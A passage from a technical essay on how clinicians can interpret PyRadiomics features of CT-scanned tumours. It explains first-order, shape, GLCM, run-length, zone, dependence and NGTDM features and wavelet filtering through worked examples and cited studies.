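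Noise also strongly affects entropy. In the table of imaginary tumours, noise alone gives the evenly solid tumour an entropy of 2.1 bits, and adding a second tissue that differs by 600 HU raises it by only 0.7 bits. A clinician can't tell from a high entropy alone whether the tumour contains several tissues or the scan was noisy.

Energy has a more basic problem, because its meaning depends on a setting. By default, PyRadiomics applies no shift and squares the raw Hounsfield values. A ground-glass voxel at −420 HU then contributes 176,400 and a solid voxel at 40 HU only 1,600, a 110-fold difference. For CT, the documentation suggests a shift such as 2,000, which makes every value positive. The solid voxel then contributes 1.7 times as much as the ground-glass one. Energy is also a sum over all voxels, so it grows with the size of the tumour. Root mean square avoids most of this growth by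 averaging, but it still depends on the shift.

### Fourteen measures of the outline

The shape features fall into five groups.

| Group | Features |
| --- | --- |
| Size | mesh volume, voxel volume, surface area |
| Diameter | maximum 3D diameter, maximum 2D diameter in each of three planes |
| Axis length | major, minor and least axis length |
| Proportion | elongation, flatness |
| Irregularity | sphericity, surface-to-volume ratio |

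Ten of the fourteen features, all those in the first three groups, mainly measure tumour size. A clinician needs no training to understand a volume or a diameter, but a few details can mislead. Lung-RADS uses the mean diameter of a nodule, whereas the software finds the largest distance between any two points on the surface. Two spicules on opposite sides can double this maximum diameter without adding much to the tumour's volume.

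The axis lengths are further from what a ruler would measure. The software finds the direction in which the voxels are most spread out, then the directions of second-most and least spread at right angles to it. Each axis length is four times the square root of the variance of the voxel positions along its direction. For a solid ball 20 mm across, this gives 17.9 mm. In the lung cancer that Zwanenburg and colleagues use as a benchmark, the major axis length is 93 mm and the maximum diameter is 125 mm. The ellipsoid with these axes has a smaller volume than that tumour, although PyRadiomics' documentation describes it as enclosing the tumour.

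Elongation is the minor axis length divided by the major axis length, and flatness is the least axis length divided by the major. Both names are misleading because lower values mean a more elongated or flatter tumour. An elongation of 1 means the tumour is not elongated, and values near 0 describe a threadlike one. A clinician who read that "high elongation" had raised a patient's predicted risk would naturally imagine a long, thin tumour, when the tumour was in fact round.

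### How a mesh supplies volume and surface area

The irregularity features need an accurate surface area, so the software covers the tumour with a mesh of triangles, using a method called marching cubes. Adding up the outer faces of the voxels would overestimate the area because those faces form steps. For a ball, the total is 1.5 times the true area, however small the voxels are.

The method moves a small cube through the mask, with its eight corners always on eight neighbouring voxels. Each corner is either inside or outside the tumour, so there are 256 possible patterns. For each pattern, a lookup table lists the triangles that separate the inside corners from the outside ones. Each triangle's corners lie halfway between an inside voxel and an outside one.

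The surface area A is the sum of the areas of the triangles. For the volume V, the software joins each triangle to a fixed point to make a tetrahedron, a pyramid with a triangular base. It adds up the tetrahedra, counting each as positive or negative according to which way its triangle faces, and the parts outside the tumour cancel out. If a, b and c are the corners of a triangle, the formulas are:

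A = Σ ½ |(b − a) × (c − a)|

V = |Σ a · (b × c) / 6|

The simplest case is a mask of one voxel, 1 mm on a side. Its mesh has eight triangles, which form two square pyramids joined at the base. Each triangle has an area of 0.217 mm² and contributes 0.0208 mm³, so the surface area A is 1.73 mm² and the volume V is 0.17 mm³, a sixth of the voxel's volume. The relative difference between mesh and voxel volumes shrinks as the tumour grows. For a small test object, Zwanenburg and colleagues give a volume of 592 mm³ by counting voxels and 556 mm³ from the mesh. For the benchmark lung cancer, the two methods give about 359,000 and 358,000 mm³.

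### Why a smooth nodule can look irregular

Surface-to-volume ratio is the tumour's surface area (A) divided by its volume (V). According to PyRadiomics' documentation, a lower value indicates a more compact, sphere-like shape, but the value also depends partly on the tumour's volume.

| | Smooth sphere, 10 mm across | Irregular tumour with the volume of a 20 mm sphere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Volume | 524 mm³ | 4,189 mm³ |
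| Surface area | 314 mm² | 2,094 mm² |
| Sphericity | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Surface-to-volume ratio | 0.60 per mm | 0.50 per mm |

The irregular 20 mm tumour has two thirds more surface than a ball of the same volume, yet the smooth 10 mm nodule has the higher surface-to-volume ratio. Someone who took the ratio as a measure of irregularity would rank the two the wrong way round. Area grows with the square of the diameter and volume with the cube, so every shape has a lower ratio when it is larger. The ratio equals 6 / (d × sphericity), where d is the diameter of a ball with the same volume. The 20 mm tumour would need a sphericity of 0.5 to match the 10 mm nodule. The benchmark lung cancer is irregular but has the volume of an 88 mm ball, and its ratio is only 0.10 per mm.

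Sphericity removes the effect of size:

sphericity = (36πV²)^(1/3) / A

Sphericity is the surface area of a ball with the same volume as the tumour, divided by the tumour's own surface area. A ball scores 1, and a tumour with twice the surface area of that ball scores 0.5. Computing the area from voxel faces would give a perfect ball a sphericity of 0.67, slightly below the 0.68 that the benchmark lung cancer has when the software uses a mesh.

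Limkin, Reuzé and colleagues (2019), in *The complexity of tumor shape, spiculatedness, correlates with tumor radiomic shape features*, tested sphericity and surface-to-volume ratio on scans of 28 3D-printed plastic tumours, ranging from nearly smooth to very spiky. Five people sorted the models by eye and got the order almost right, so people can see this property. When all the models were scaled to the same volume, both features followed the order of spikiness almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The team then varied the volume of three models from 25% to 150% of the original. Sphericity changed by less than 6%, compared with 70% between the smoothest and spikiest models. Surface-to-volume ratio changed by about 54%, nearly as much as the 70% it had changed with spikiness.

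Papers also use "compactness" for at least three different formulas, according to Limkin and colleagues. One of these changed by about 90% when only volume changed, so a reader needs the formula as well as the name.

### When sphericity reflects spiculation

A ragged edge greatly increases a nodule's surface area but barely changes its volume, so spicules can lower sphericity. For example, adding twelve spicules, each 1 mm wide and 8 mm long, to a smooth 15 mm nodule increases its surface area by 43% and its volume by only 4%, which reduces its sphericity from 1.0 to 0.72.

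This holds only if the outline follows the spicules. If the person or program drawing the outline cuts them off at the base, the outlined nodule becomes a ball with a sphericity of 1.0, and the feature does not reflect the most suspicious thing about the nodule. Spicules are easy to lose because a strand thinner than a voxel shares its voxel with lung and looks like faint haze. Outlining was unusually easy for Limkin and colleagues because their plastic models lay in air, and a simple intensity threshold traced every spike.

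Some outlining methods remove spicules on purpose. Borguezan and colleagues drew their outlines to avoid touching the edges of the nodule, and their software subtracted vessels, airways and scars. That is reasonable for a study of density, but spicules are often scar tissue, so a sphericity value from such an outline would not reflect them.

Smooth tumours can also have low sphericity if they are elongated or flattened. A smooth ellipsoid five times as long as it is wide has a sphericity of 0.73, almost the same as the nodule with twelve spicules. *LungCraft*, a lung cancer model, takes low values as a sign of irregular tumour boundaries. *Interpretability of radiomics models is improved when using feature group selection strategies*, a study of kidney tumours, takes them as a sign of flattening, and found a correlation of 0.58 between sphericity and flatness. Other shape features can usually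 show which cause applies. The ellipsoid has an elongation of 0.2, while the spiculated nodule's would be close to 1. In real lung tumours, *Associations between radiologist-defined semantic and automatically computed radiomic features* found that strongly lobulated and spiculated tumours tend to have lower sphericity.

### Which of these features pass premise 2

The table shows, for each group of features, whether a clinician with the scan and the tumour outline can say what makes a value high. A feature can pass this test without being medically useful.

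| Features | What makes the value high | Can a clinician tell? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean, median, minimum, maximum, percentiles (6) | denser tissue | Yes, if the outline leaves out surrounding lung |
| Variance, range and the other measures of spread (5) | tissues of different density | Yes, if the difference is well above the noise |
| Skewness (1) | a minority of much brighter voxels | Yes, if the value is well away from zero |
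| Kurtosis (1) | a few extreme voxels, bright or dark | No |
| Entropy, uniformity (2) | for entropy, voxels spread over many grey levels; for uniformity, few levels | No, because noise has the same effect as mixed tissue |
| Energy, total energy, root mean square (3) | values far from zero, plus size for the two energies | No, unless the shift and the volume are known |
| Volumes, surface area, diameters, axis lengths (10) | a larger tumour | Yes, though a ragged edge also raises surface area and maximum diameter |
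| Elongation, flatness (2) | a less elongated or less flat tumour | Yes, if the reader knows that the scales are reversed |
| Sphericity (1) | a rounder, smoother tumour | Yes for roundness; for spiculation, only if the outline includes the spicules and the tumour is not elongated or flat |
| Surface-to-volume ratio (1) | a smaller or more irregular tumour | No, unless the volume is known |

By this count, 25 of the 32 features pass, most with conditions. The seven that fail are kurtosis, entropy, uniformity, the three energy features and surface-to-volume ratio. The ratings by Santinha and colleagues and by Neha and Shukla are therefore fair for these two families as a whole but too generous for those seven. Nearly all the conditions concern the outline and the noise in the scan. A feature's name and value don't show whether these conditions are met, so a clinician can check them only by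 looking at the image with the outline drawn on it.

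## The grey-level co-occurrence matrix: counting pairs of neighbours

The grey-level co-occurrence matrix (GLCM) records which grey levels lie next to each other, so it can distinguish Patches A and B, which first-order features cannot do. It supplies more of the default texture features than any of the other four matrices.

For a chosen distance and direction, say one voxel to the right, the software records the grey level of each voxel in the tumour and of its neighbour. The cell in row i and column j of the matrix holds the number of times levels i and j occur together. By default, PyRadiomics counts every pair in both directions, so a 1 beside a 2 adds one to cell (1,2) and one to cell (2,1), which makes the matrix symmetric. It then divides each count by the total to give p(i,j), the share of all counted pairs with level i first and level j second.

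### Building the matrix by hand

The top row of Patch A, 1 1 2 2, contains three side-by-side pairs: 1-1, 1-2 and 2-2. The patch's four rows contain 12 pairs, and counting each one in both directions gives a total count of 24.

```
Patch A, horizontal      Patch B, horizontal

      1   2   3                1   2   3
1     8   2   2          1     0   8   4
2     2   4   0          2     8   0   0
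3     2   0   4          3     4   0   0
```

The diagonal from top left to bottom right holds the pairs of equal neighbours. Patch A has 16 of its 24 entries there, and Patch B has none.

Each GLCM feature boils such a matrix down to one number. Contrast, the simplest, squares the difference between the two levels in every pair and takes the average:

contrast = Σ (i − j)² p(i,j)

In Patch A, four entries differ by one level and four by two, so contrast is (4 × 1 + 4 × 4) / 24 = 0.83. In Patch B, 16 entries differ by one level and eight by two, which gives (16 × 1 + 8 × 4) / 24 = 2.0.

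### Thirteen directions

A voxel inside a three-dimensional tumour has 26 neighbours, of which 6 share a face with it, 12 share an edge and 8 share only a corner. Because the matrix is symmetric, opposite directions such as left and right count as one, which leaves 13. PyRadiomics builds a matrix for each direction, computes the feature on each matrix, and reports the mean of the 13 values.

A flat patch has only four directions, and the two patches show how much they can disagree.

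| Direction | Contrast, Patch A | Contrast, Patch B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Horizontal | 0.83 | 2.00 |
| Vertical | 0.17 | 2.50 |
| Diagonal, down to the right | 1.11 | 0.22 |
| Diagonal, down to the left | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Mean | 0.72 | 1.29 |

On the diagonals, however, Patch A has the higher contrast. Patch B looks scattered, but it contains diagonal stripes of equal or similar grey levels, which its mean of 1.29 does not reveal.

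Averaging makes sense because turning an image by 90 degrees swaps its directional values without changing its texture. A classifier that used those values directly could therefore give the same land two different labels, as Shanmugam, Haralick and Bosley (1973) explain in *Land Use Classification Using Texture Information in ERTS-A MSS Imagery*. They used both the average over the directions and the range, which is the gap between the highest and lowest value, whereas PyRadiomics returns only the average. The range would be 2.28 for Patch B and 0.94 for Patch A, which at least suggests that Patch B has a grain.

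### Sandstone, farmland and water

In *Textural Features for Image Classification*, Haralick, Shanmugam and Dinstein (1973) proposed 14 measures computed from the matrix. They assumed that the average relationship between neighbouring grey tones contains all the texture information in an image. They did not design the measures for tumours, and tested them on microscope photographs of five kinds of sandstone, aerial photographs of eight kinds of land use, and satellite images of seven. The classifiers correctly classified 89%, 82% and 83% of the test images, respectively.

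The features were meant to sort images, which they can do even if nobody knows what they measure. Haralick and colleagues write that although the features contain information about texture, it is "hard to identify which specific textural characteristic" each one represents. Shanmugam and colleagues write that, with little or no theory to guide the choice, feature extraction is "determined intuitively, rationalized heuristically, and later justified pragmatically and empirically". Radiomics papers that call the same formulas interpretable claim more for them than their inventors did.

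In the satellite work, before counting pairs, Shanmugam and colleagues sorted each image's intensities into grey levels that held equal numbers of points, so that a dark image and a bright image of the same land would have the same features. PyRadiomics instead numbers the levels from the tumour's darkest voxel, so some GLCM features depend more on brightness than on arrangement. Joint average is the mean grey level of the paired voxels. Autocorrelation, which PyRadiomics describes as a measure of how fine or coarse the texture is, multiplies the two levels in each pair and averages the products. It is 3.3 for Patch A's horizontal pairs. If the tumour outline included a single voxel of lung at −500 HU outside the patch, the patch's levels would become 21, 22 and 23, and the same pairs would give 473.

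### Which features a person can picture

The next table lists the features that papers report most often, with their values for the two horizontal matrices. The last column grades each feature by whether someone told that its value is "high" could say what to look for on the scan. μ is the mean grey level over all the pairs, and σ² is the variance of the grey level. H is the entropy of the individual grey levels, and I is 2H minus the joint entropy.

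| Feature | Formula | Patch A | Patch B | Can a person picture a high value? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contrast | Σ (i − j)² p(i,j) | 0.83 | 2.00 | Yes |
| Inverse difference moment | Σ p(i,j) / (1 + (i − j)²) | 0.78 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Correlation | (Σ i j p(i,j) − μ²) / σ² | 0.39 | −0.80 | Partly |
| Cluster shade | Σ (i + j − 2μ)³ p(i,j) | 1.50 | 0.07 | Partly |
| Joint energy | Σ p(i,j)² | 0.19 | 0.28 | No |
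| Joint entropy | −Σ p(i,j) log₂ p(i,j) | 2.58 | 1.92 | No |
| Informational measure of correlation 1 | −I / H | −0.28 | −0.69 | No |
| Informational measure of correlation 2 | √(1 − e^(−2I)) | 0.75 | 0.93 | No |
| Cluster prominence | Σ (i + j − 2μ)⁴ p(i,j) | 8.23 | 0.07 | No |

High contrast means large or frequent steps between neighbours. In the imaginary part-solid tumour of the previous section, a 15 mm nodule with an 8.8 mm solid core, about 8% of side-by-side pairs would straddle the edge of the core. Each of these pairs differs by 600 HU, or 24 levels, which gives a squared difference of 576 and brings the contrast above 40. A radiologist can see that edge. Low contrast is harder to interpret, because scanner noise of 25 HU, if independent between neighbouring voxels, is enough to give an evenly solid tumour a contrast of about 2.2, slightly more than Patch B's.

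Inverse difference moment, also called homogeneity, instead gives more weight to pairs with similar grey levels. A pair of equal levels counts 1, a one-level step 0.5, a two-level step 0.2 and a 24-level step almost nothing, so the feature is roughly the share of neighbouring pairs that match. A person can picture a high value as smoothness.

Correlation is high when voxels brighter than average have bright neighbours and darker ones have dark neighbours, as in a tumour made of large patches. PyRadiomics' documentation gives its range as 0 to 1, but Patch B has −0.80 because its bright voxels always sit beside dark ones. An evenly solid tumour with independent noise would be close to 0, so the most uniform tissue can have a low correlation. Shanmugam and colleagues saw a mild version of this in satellite images, where mostly flat water had an average correlation of 0.53 and grassland 0.63,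 and attributed it to noise.

Cluster shade is similar to the skewness of the sum of the two grey levels in a pair. A clinician can picture a high value as a small bright clump in darker tissue, though the value doesn't show how many clumps there are.

### Energy, entropy and the informational measures

Joint energy and joint entropy are harder to interpret than they sound. PyRadiomics calls energy a measure of "homogeneous patterns" and joint entropy a measure of randomness. Patch A, with its three uniform blocks, has the lower energy and the higher entropy, the opposite of what those descriptions suggest, even when the values are averaged over all four directions.

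Both features depend on how many kinds of pair an image contains, whether or not the two voxels in a pair are alike. Patch B has only two kinds of horizontal pair, 1-2 and 1-3, while Patch A has five. A clinician who reads "high entropy, therefore heterogeneous" would wrongly pick Patch A as the more heterogeneous. Energy served its original purpose well. In the satellite images, it averaged 0.082 for water and 0.0087 for grassland, because water had a few dominant combinations of grey tones and grassland had many. Water also happened to be smooth, so the formula agreed with the everyday meaning of "homogeneous".

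The two informational measures of correlation depend on the mutual information, I, which is how much you learn about a voxel's level from knowing its neighbour's. In Patch B, I is exactly 1 bit. Every horizontal neighbour of a 2 or a 3 is a 1, and no horizontal neighbour of a 1 is a 1, so knowing one voxel's level answers one yes-or-no question about the next. In Patch A, I is 0.42 bits. PyRadiomics links these features to the "complexity" of the texture, but a perfect chessboard, one of the simplest textures, has an informational measure 1 of −1, the extreme value. A tumour split into two large uniform halves also comes close to −1. Informational measure 1 is always zero or negative, and a higher value means less dependence between neighbours.

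### Cluster prominence

Cluster prominence is the hardest of the nine to picture. The software adds the two levels in each pair, subtracts the average sum (3.5 in Patch A), raises the result to the fourth power, and averages over all pairs.

| Pair | Sum | Deviation from 3.5 | Fourth power | Entries out of 24 | Share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1-1 | 2 | −1.5 | 5.06 | 8 | 21% |
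| 1-2 | 3 | −0.5 | 0.06 | 4 | under 1% |
| 2-2 and 1-3 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 8 | under 1% |
| 3-3 | 6 | 2.5 | 39.06 | 4 | 79% |

Two of the twelve pairs, the ones inside the block of 3s, supply 79% of the value. The sharpest edges in the patch, where a 1 is next to a 3, contribute almost nothing, because a dark voxel and a bright one add up to roughly the average for a pair.

The published descriptions of cluster prominence don't help. Gorji and colleagues, whose dictionary translates features into plain words, describe it as "Sharp intensity differences in clustered regions", but the formula nearly cancels sharp differences between neighbours. PyRadiomics describes a higher value as indicating more asymmetry about the mean. But cluster prominence, like kurtosis, uses a fourth power, so a high value can come from either a lopsided or a balanced distribution. A patch whose left half is all 1s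 and right half all 3s is balanced, with a cluster shade of 0, yet its prominence is 10.7, higher than Patch A's 8.2.

The size of the number doesn't help a reader picture the tumour either. With 25 HU of noise and 25 HU bins, the evenly solid imaginary tumour would have a prominence of about 12. If 2% of it were a clump of calcium at 400 HU, the value would be about 13,000. The same amount of air at −320 HU would give the same value, as with kurtosis. The part-solid tumour would reach about 450,000. Someone who knew all this could infer from 450,000 that the tumour contains tissues of very different density, but the mean and the 90th percentile already show that in Hounsfield units.

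### Do people see pair statistics?

People may see texture using something like the GLCM, even if they can't put it into words. Vision scientists have tested a closely related idea. In 1962 Béla Julesz of Bell Laboratories began asking why people tell some textures apart instantly and others only after careful scrutiny. About a decade later, he and his colleagues conjectured that people cannot tell two textures apart at a glance if their second-order statistics are equal. These statistics are the probabilities that two points at a given distance and direction have a given pair of shades, which a GLCM records for one distance.

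The conjecture survived many experiments in the 1970s (Yellott, 1993, *Implications of triple correlation uniqueness for texture statistics and the Julesz conjecture*), but Julesz had abandoned it by 1981, after his laboratory and others found textures with equal second-order statistics that people tell apart without effort. In one pair from Julesz (1981), *A Theory of Preattentive Texture Discrimination Based on First-Order Statistics of Textons*, the textures are made of small line figures that differ in their number of loose line ends.

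The paper also shows the reverse, that people can miss a difference in how often pairs of dots match. Julesz took a small square of eight black and eight white dots, repeated it every eight dots, filled the gaps at random, and set the result beside a random area. Two dots eight apart matched 62.5% of the time in the patterned area and 50% in the random one, yet the border between them was invisible. When he put vertical bars in the small squares, the match rate stayed the same but the area stood out at once. He concluded that people respond to the density of a few local features, such as elongated blobs and their ends, which he called textons.

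Yellott objects that most of the counterexamples are not exact. The methods for generating the textures produce equal statistics on average, but the statistics of any two finished images differ, often by a lot. The best counterexample he found was a set of textures by André Gagalowicz, which are easy to tell apart although their pair statistics differ by only about 2%. I think that is close enough to refute the conjecture for practical purposes, and so does Yellott.

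A GLCM value can therefore differ from what a radiologist sees. Two tumours can look plainly different and have nearly the same pair counts, or look the same and have different pair counts. The experiments used black and white dots shown briefly, whereas a radiologist has grey images, training and more time. Many textures with equal pair statistics did look alike to Julesz's observers, so pair counts probably capture a fair part of what people notice. He also found that people missed regularities linking dots more than two or three apart, which gives some support to a matrix that compares only immediate neighbours. But no experiment in this line of work asked anyone to estimate a GLCM feature by eye.

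### One value, many images

*Every discrete, finite image is uniquely determined by its dipole histogram* (Chubb and Yellott, 2000) proves that the counts of every pair of shades at every displacement completely determine a finite rectangular image. It also corrects an earlier paper by Yellott, whose supposedly exact counterexamples match only in their black-to-black pairs. Displacements up to half the image's width and height are enough to reconstruct it, so for a slice 30 voxels square, pairs up to 15 voxels apart in each direction are enough.

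A GLCM feature contains far less information. PyRadiomics counts pairs one voxel apart in 13 directions, reduces the matrix for each direction to a single number, and averages the 13 numbers. Even a 4-by-4 patch with three grey levels has 43 million possible versions, and about 2.1 million of them have the same horizontal contrast as Patch A. Here are two.

```
Patch A        Fine check     Bright speck

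1 1 2 2        1 2 1 2        1 1 1 1
1 1 2 2        2 1 2 1        1 3 1 1
1 1 3 3        1 2 1 2        1 2 1 1
1 1 3 3        2 2 1 1        1 1 1 1
```

All three images have a horizontal contrast of 0.83, but a radiologist would describe them respectively as three blocks, a fine mottle and a spot in uniform tissue. Averaging the contrast over directions would separate these three, but other sets of images have the same average, and some have the same contrast in every direction.

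Reversing the order of a tumour's grey levels, as in a photographic negative, leaves eight of the nine features in the table unchanged and changes only the sign of the ninth, cluster shade. A bright core in a dark rim therefore has the same contrast, correlation and cluster prominence as its exact negative, a dark core in a bright rim, although the first might be a part-solid nodule and the second a solid nodule with a hollow centre.

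Joint energy, joint entropy and the two informational measures depend even less on appearance because, like first-order entropy, they are unaffected by how far apart the grey levels are. If Patch A's three blocks were lung, soft tissue and calcium instead of faintly different soft tissues, all four values would stay the same in every direction.

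## Runs, zones, dependence, local differences and filtered images

The other 51 default texture features come from the four remaining matrices, which record arrangements larger than pairs of neighbours. All four use the same grey levels as the GLCM, and software can also compute them from filtered copies of the scan.

### Runs of equal voxels

A run is an unbroken straight line of voxels with the same grey level. PyRadiomics cites a 1975 paper by M. M. Galloway for the idea of counting runs. To build the grey-level run length matrix (GLRLM), the software follows every line of voxels in a chosen direction and adds one to row i, column j for each run of grey level i and length j.

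```
Patch A, horizontal      Patch B, horizontal

length    1   2          length    1   2
level 1   0   4          level 1   8   0
level 2   0   2          level 2   4   0
level 3   0   2          level 3   4   0
```

Patch A has eight runs of two voxels, and Patch B has sixteen runs of one voxel. In the formulas below, P(i,j) is the count in a cell, N_r is the number of runs and N is the number of voxels.

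| Feature | Formula | Patch A | Patch B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short run emphasis | Σ [P(i,j) / j²] / N_r | 0.25 | 1 |
| Long run emphasis | Σ [P(i,j) × j²] / N_r | 4 | 1 |
| Run percentage | N_r / N | 0.5 | 1 |

PyRadiomics averages over directions here too, which narrows the gap. Averaged over the four directions of a flat patch, short run emphasis is 0.44 for Patch A and 0.83 for Patch B, whose main diagonal is a run of four 1s.

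A person can picture short runs as a fine texture and long runs as a coarse one, but nearly all runs in real tumours are short. In the benchmark lung cancer of Zwanenburg and colleagues, run percentage is between 0.55 and 0.70, depending on the processing steps, so the average run is 1.4 to 1.8 voxels long. An evenly solid tumour with 25 HU of independent noise and 25 HU bins would have a run percentage of about 0.73. A high run percentage could therefore equally come from a finely mottled tumour or a uniform tumour on a noisy scan.

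The non-uniformity features are worse, because the PyRadiomics documentation reverses their meaning. Normalised run length non-uniformity adds up the squared number of runs at each length and divides by the square of the total number of runs, N_r². As Zwanenburg and colleagues correctly describe, the value is low when the runs are spread evenly over the lengths. It reaches its maximum of 1 when all runs have the same length, as the horizontal runs in Patch A do. PyRadiomics instead describes a lower value as indicating more homogeneity among run lengths. Grey-level non-uniformity has the same problem. A tumour with a single grey level scores 1 on the normalised version, and one whose runs are spread evenly over ten levels scores 0.1. The version without normalisation also increases with tumour size.

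### Connected zones

Thibault, Fertil and colleagues developed the grey-level size zone matrix (GLSZM) in 2009 to classify cell nuclei from patients with progeria, a rare disease of accelerated ageing. The protein they stained spreads evenly through a healthy nucleus and unevenly through an abnormal one, but run lengths had done poorly at telling the two apart. They explain in *Texture Indexes and Gray Level Size Zone Matrix* that an even texture consists of large areas of one intensity, not of line segments in a particular direction, so they counted areas instead.

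A zone is a group of connected voxels with the same grey level. Voxels are connected if they share a face, an edge or a corner. The size zone matrix counts zones by grey level (rows) and size (columns). It does not depend on direction, so rotating the image by 90 degrees does not change it.

Patch A has three zones, of 8, 4 and 4 voxels. Patch B has six zones: one of eight 1s, one of four 2s, and four of a single 3 each. The main features are as follows, where N_z is the number of zones.

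| Feature | Formula | Patch A | Patch B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small area emphasis | Σ [P(i,j) / j²] / N_z | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| Large area emphasis | Σ [P(i,j) × j²] / N_z | 32 | 14 |
| Zone percentage | N_z / N | 0.19 | 0.38 |

These values rank the patches as a person would, but the largest zone has eight voxels in both. The zone is a solid block in Patch A, but in Patch B it consists of eight 1s that touch only at their corners, like the black squares of a chessboard, and a person would not see them as one area.

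Corner contact has a stronger effect in three dimensions, where each voxel has 26 neighbours. According to percolation theory, the mathematics of random connections, a randomly scattered grey level starts to form a single zone running through the whole tumour once it fills more than about a tenth of the voxels. In the evenly solid tumour with 25 HU of noise, three grey levels would easily pass this threshold, with about 38%, 26% and 22% of the voxels. They would form three huge, intertwined zones and produce a very high large area emphasis, which PyRadiomics associates with coarse texture, even though the scan would show uniform tissue with fine grain.

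Thibault and colleagues found another weakness themselves. Logistic regression on 11 zone features classified 91.1% of the nuclei correctly, compared with 90% for the best set of GLCM features and 84.8% for run lengths. An expert who sorted the same nuclei twice agreed with the earlier classification only 86 to 89% of the time. Most of the remaining serious errors were nuclei with large, even areas of very different brightness, which the model classified as homogeneous because their zones were large. Adding two measures of variance raised accuracy to 92.6%. Patch A is a small example of even areas that differ in brightness, and a part-solid nodule is another example.

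### Similar neighbours

The grey-level dependence matrix (GLDM) comes from *Neighboring gray level dependence matrix for texture classification* (Sun and Wee, 1983). For each voxel, the software counts how many surrounding voxels have the same grey level, within a chosen tolerance (zero by default).

The voxel in row 2, column 2 is a 1 in both patches. Five of its eight neighbours are also 1s in Patch A, and four are in Patch B. Zwanenburg and colleagues include the voxel itself in the count, which gives 6 and 5. The voxel therefore adds one to row 1 of the matrix, in column 6 for Patch A and column 5 for Patch B. Sun and Wee used only voxels with a complete neighbourhood, but a tumour's outline is rarely a box, so the international standard counts every voxel inside the outline.

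Large dependence emphasis is the average of the squared counts, and small dependence emphasis is the average of one over the squared count. Large dependence emphasis is 21 for Patch A and 7.75 for Patch B, while small dependence emphasis is 0.05 for Patch A and 0.36 for Patch B. The patches differ much more on these averages than at the single voxel because none of the 3s in Patch B has a matching neighbour. A clinician told that a tumour has high large dependence emphasis can expect smooth tissue in which most voxels match their neighbours.

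Four of the 14 GLDM features do not measure texture: grey-level non-uniformity, grey-level variance, and low and high grey-level emphasis. They depend only on the row totals of the matrix. Every voxel has exactly one dependence count, so each row total is the number of voxels at that grey level, and together the totals form the histogram. Shuffling the voxels, which destroys a solid core, would not change these features, and they are identical for Patches A and B. PyRadiomics removed the normalised version of grey-level non-uniformity because it equals first-order uniformity, but kept the unnormalised version, which is uniformity multiplied by the number of voxels.

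Published formulas also contain mistakes, so a clinician who looks one up may find a wrong one. PyRadiomics' documentation defines small dependence emphasis with the squared grey level in the denominator. The standard uses the squared dependence count, as the feature's name implies. The printed formula is the one for low grey-level emphasis, and it gives 0.59 for both patches. Zwanenburg and colleagues corrected two formulas in Sun and Wee's original paper. As originally published, one of them, the sum of squared counts, depended strongly on the size of the region.

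Sun and Wee's features did not change when the whole image became brighter. The standard later added features modelled on the run-length family, and some of these do change because they multiply or divide by the square of the grey level. The GLRLM, GLSZM and GLDM classes each have six such features, which together make up 18 of the 51 in this section. Like the GLCM's autocorrelation, they can change greatly if the outline includes a single dark voxel of lung.

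### Local differences

The neighbouring grey tone difference matrix (NGTDM) was designed to approximate texture properties that people can see, whereas most texture formulas were designed to sort images. In *Textural features corresponding to textural properties*, Amadasun and King (1989) first defined five of these properties in words (coarseness, contrast, busyness, complexity and strength), then looked for a formula to approximate each one.

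For each voxel, the software averages the grey levels of the surrounding voxels and takes the absolute difference from the voxel's own level. At row 2, column 2 of Patch A, the neighbours average 1.5, so the difference is 0.5. In Patch B they average 1.625, and the difference is 0.625. The sum of the differences for all voxels at level i is s_i, and p_i is the share of voxels at that level.

| Level | p (both patches) | s, Patch A | s, Patch B |
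| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.33 | 6.85 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.20 | 6.53 |

Coarseness and busyness both use the weighted sum of the differences:

coarseness = 1 / Σ p_i s_i

busyness = Σ p_i s_i / Σ_i Σ_j |i p_i − j p_j|

The weighted sum is 1.94 for Patch A and 5.38 for Patch B, so coarseness is 0.51 and 0.19. The denominator of busyness happens to be 1 for both patches, so busyness is 1.94 and 5.38. Patch A is coarser and Patch B is busier, which matches how they look.

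Amadasun and King compared their NGTDM measures with people's judgements of ten natural textures, and the two rankings agreed well. Agreement was weaker when people judged how similar the textures were, possibly because people combine several cues in complex ways. NGTDM is the only one of the four matrices in this section with such a test, so it has the best evidence that people can recognise what it measures. However, the test did not use CT scans, and ranking ten distinct textures is much easier than judging faint differences inside a nodule.

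A feature's value also does not always reflect what its name suggests. Coarseness uses sums of differences, not averages, so a larger tumour with the same texture has a lower value. Busyness depends on how the software numbers the grey levels. Renumbering Patch B's levels as 21, 22 and 23 would leave its grey-level differences unchanged but reduce its busyness from 5.38 to 0.27. If a tumour has only grey levels 1 and 2, with exactly twice as many 1s as 2s, the denominator of the busyness formula is zero, so busyness has no finite value however the voxels are arranged.

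All four matrices also count in voxels, not millimetres. On a scan with voxels 1 mm wide and 2.5 mm tall, a run of three voxels is 3 mm long within a slice and 7.5 mm long across slices. Resampling to cubic voxels solves this but blends neighbouring intensities. Corral Fontecha, Miranda Bautista and colleagues (2026), in *A Voxel-Spacing-Aware Extension of PyRadiomics for Anisotropic Texture Analysis*, instead split each tall voxel into a stack of identical smaller ones before counting runs, zones and dependence. For the NGTDM, they gave more distant neighbours less weight. They checked the software on synthetic images. The standard version of PyRadiomics still counts voxels regardless of their dimensions.

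### Wavelets and the Laplacian of Gaussian

A filter replaces each voxel with a weighted sum of the voxels around it. *Standardised convolutional filtering for radiomics* (2020), a companion to the international standard, defines the common filters. The software filters the scan before it applies the tumour outline, so lung just outside the tumour can affect the filtered values just inside it.

The Haar wavelet, the simplest wavelet filter, separates slow changes from fast ones. For each pair of neighbouring voxels, it computes the average (the low-pass result, L) and half the difference (the high-pass result, H). The example below applies it to the top row of each patch, using the Hounsfield values that the levels stand for.

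| Top row | Voxels (HU) | L | H |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch A | 10, 10, 35, 35 | 10, 22.5, 35 | 0, 12.5, 0 |
| Patch B | 10, 35, 10, 60 | 22.5, 22.5, 35 | 12.5, −12.5, 25 |

The L row is a blurred version of the original. Patch A's H row is zero except at the border between blocks, while Patch B's is nonzero everywhere. Adding 500 HU to every voxel would not change the H rows, so they contain no information about overall density.

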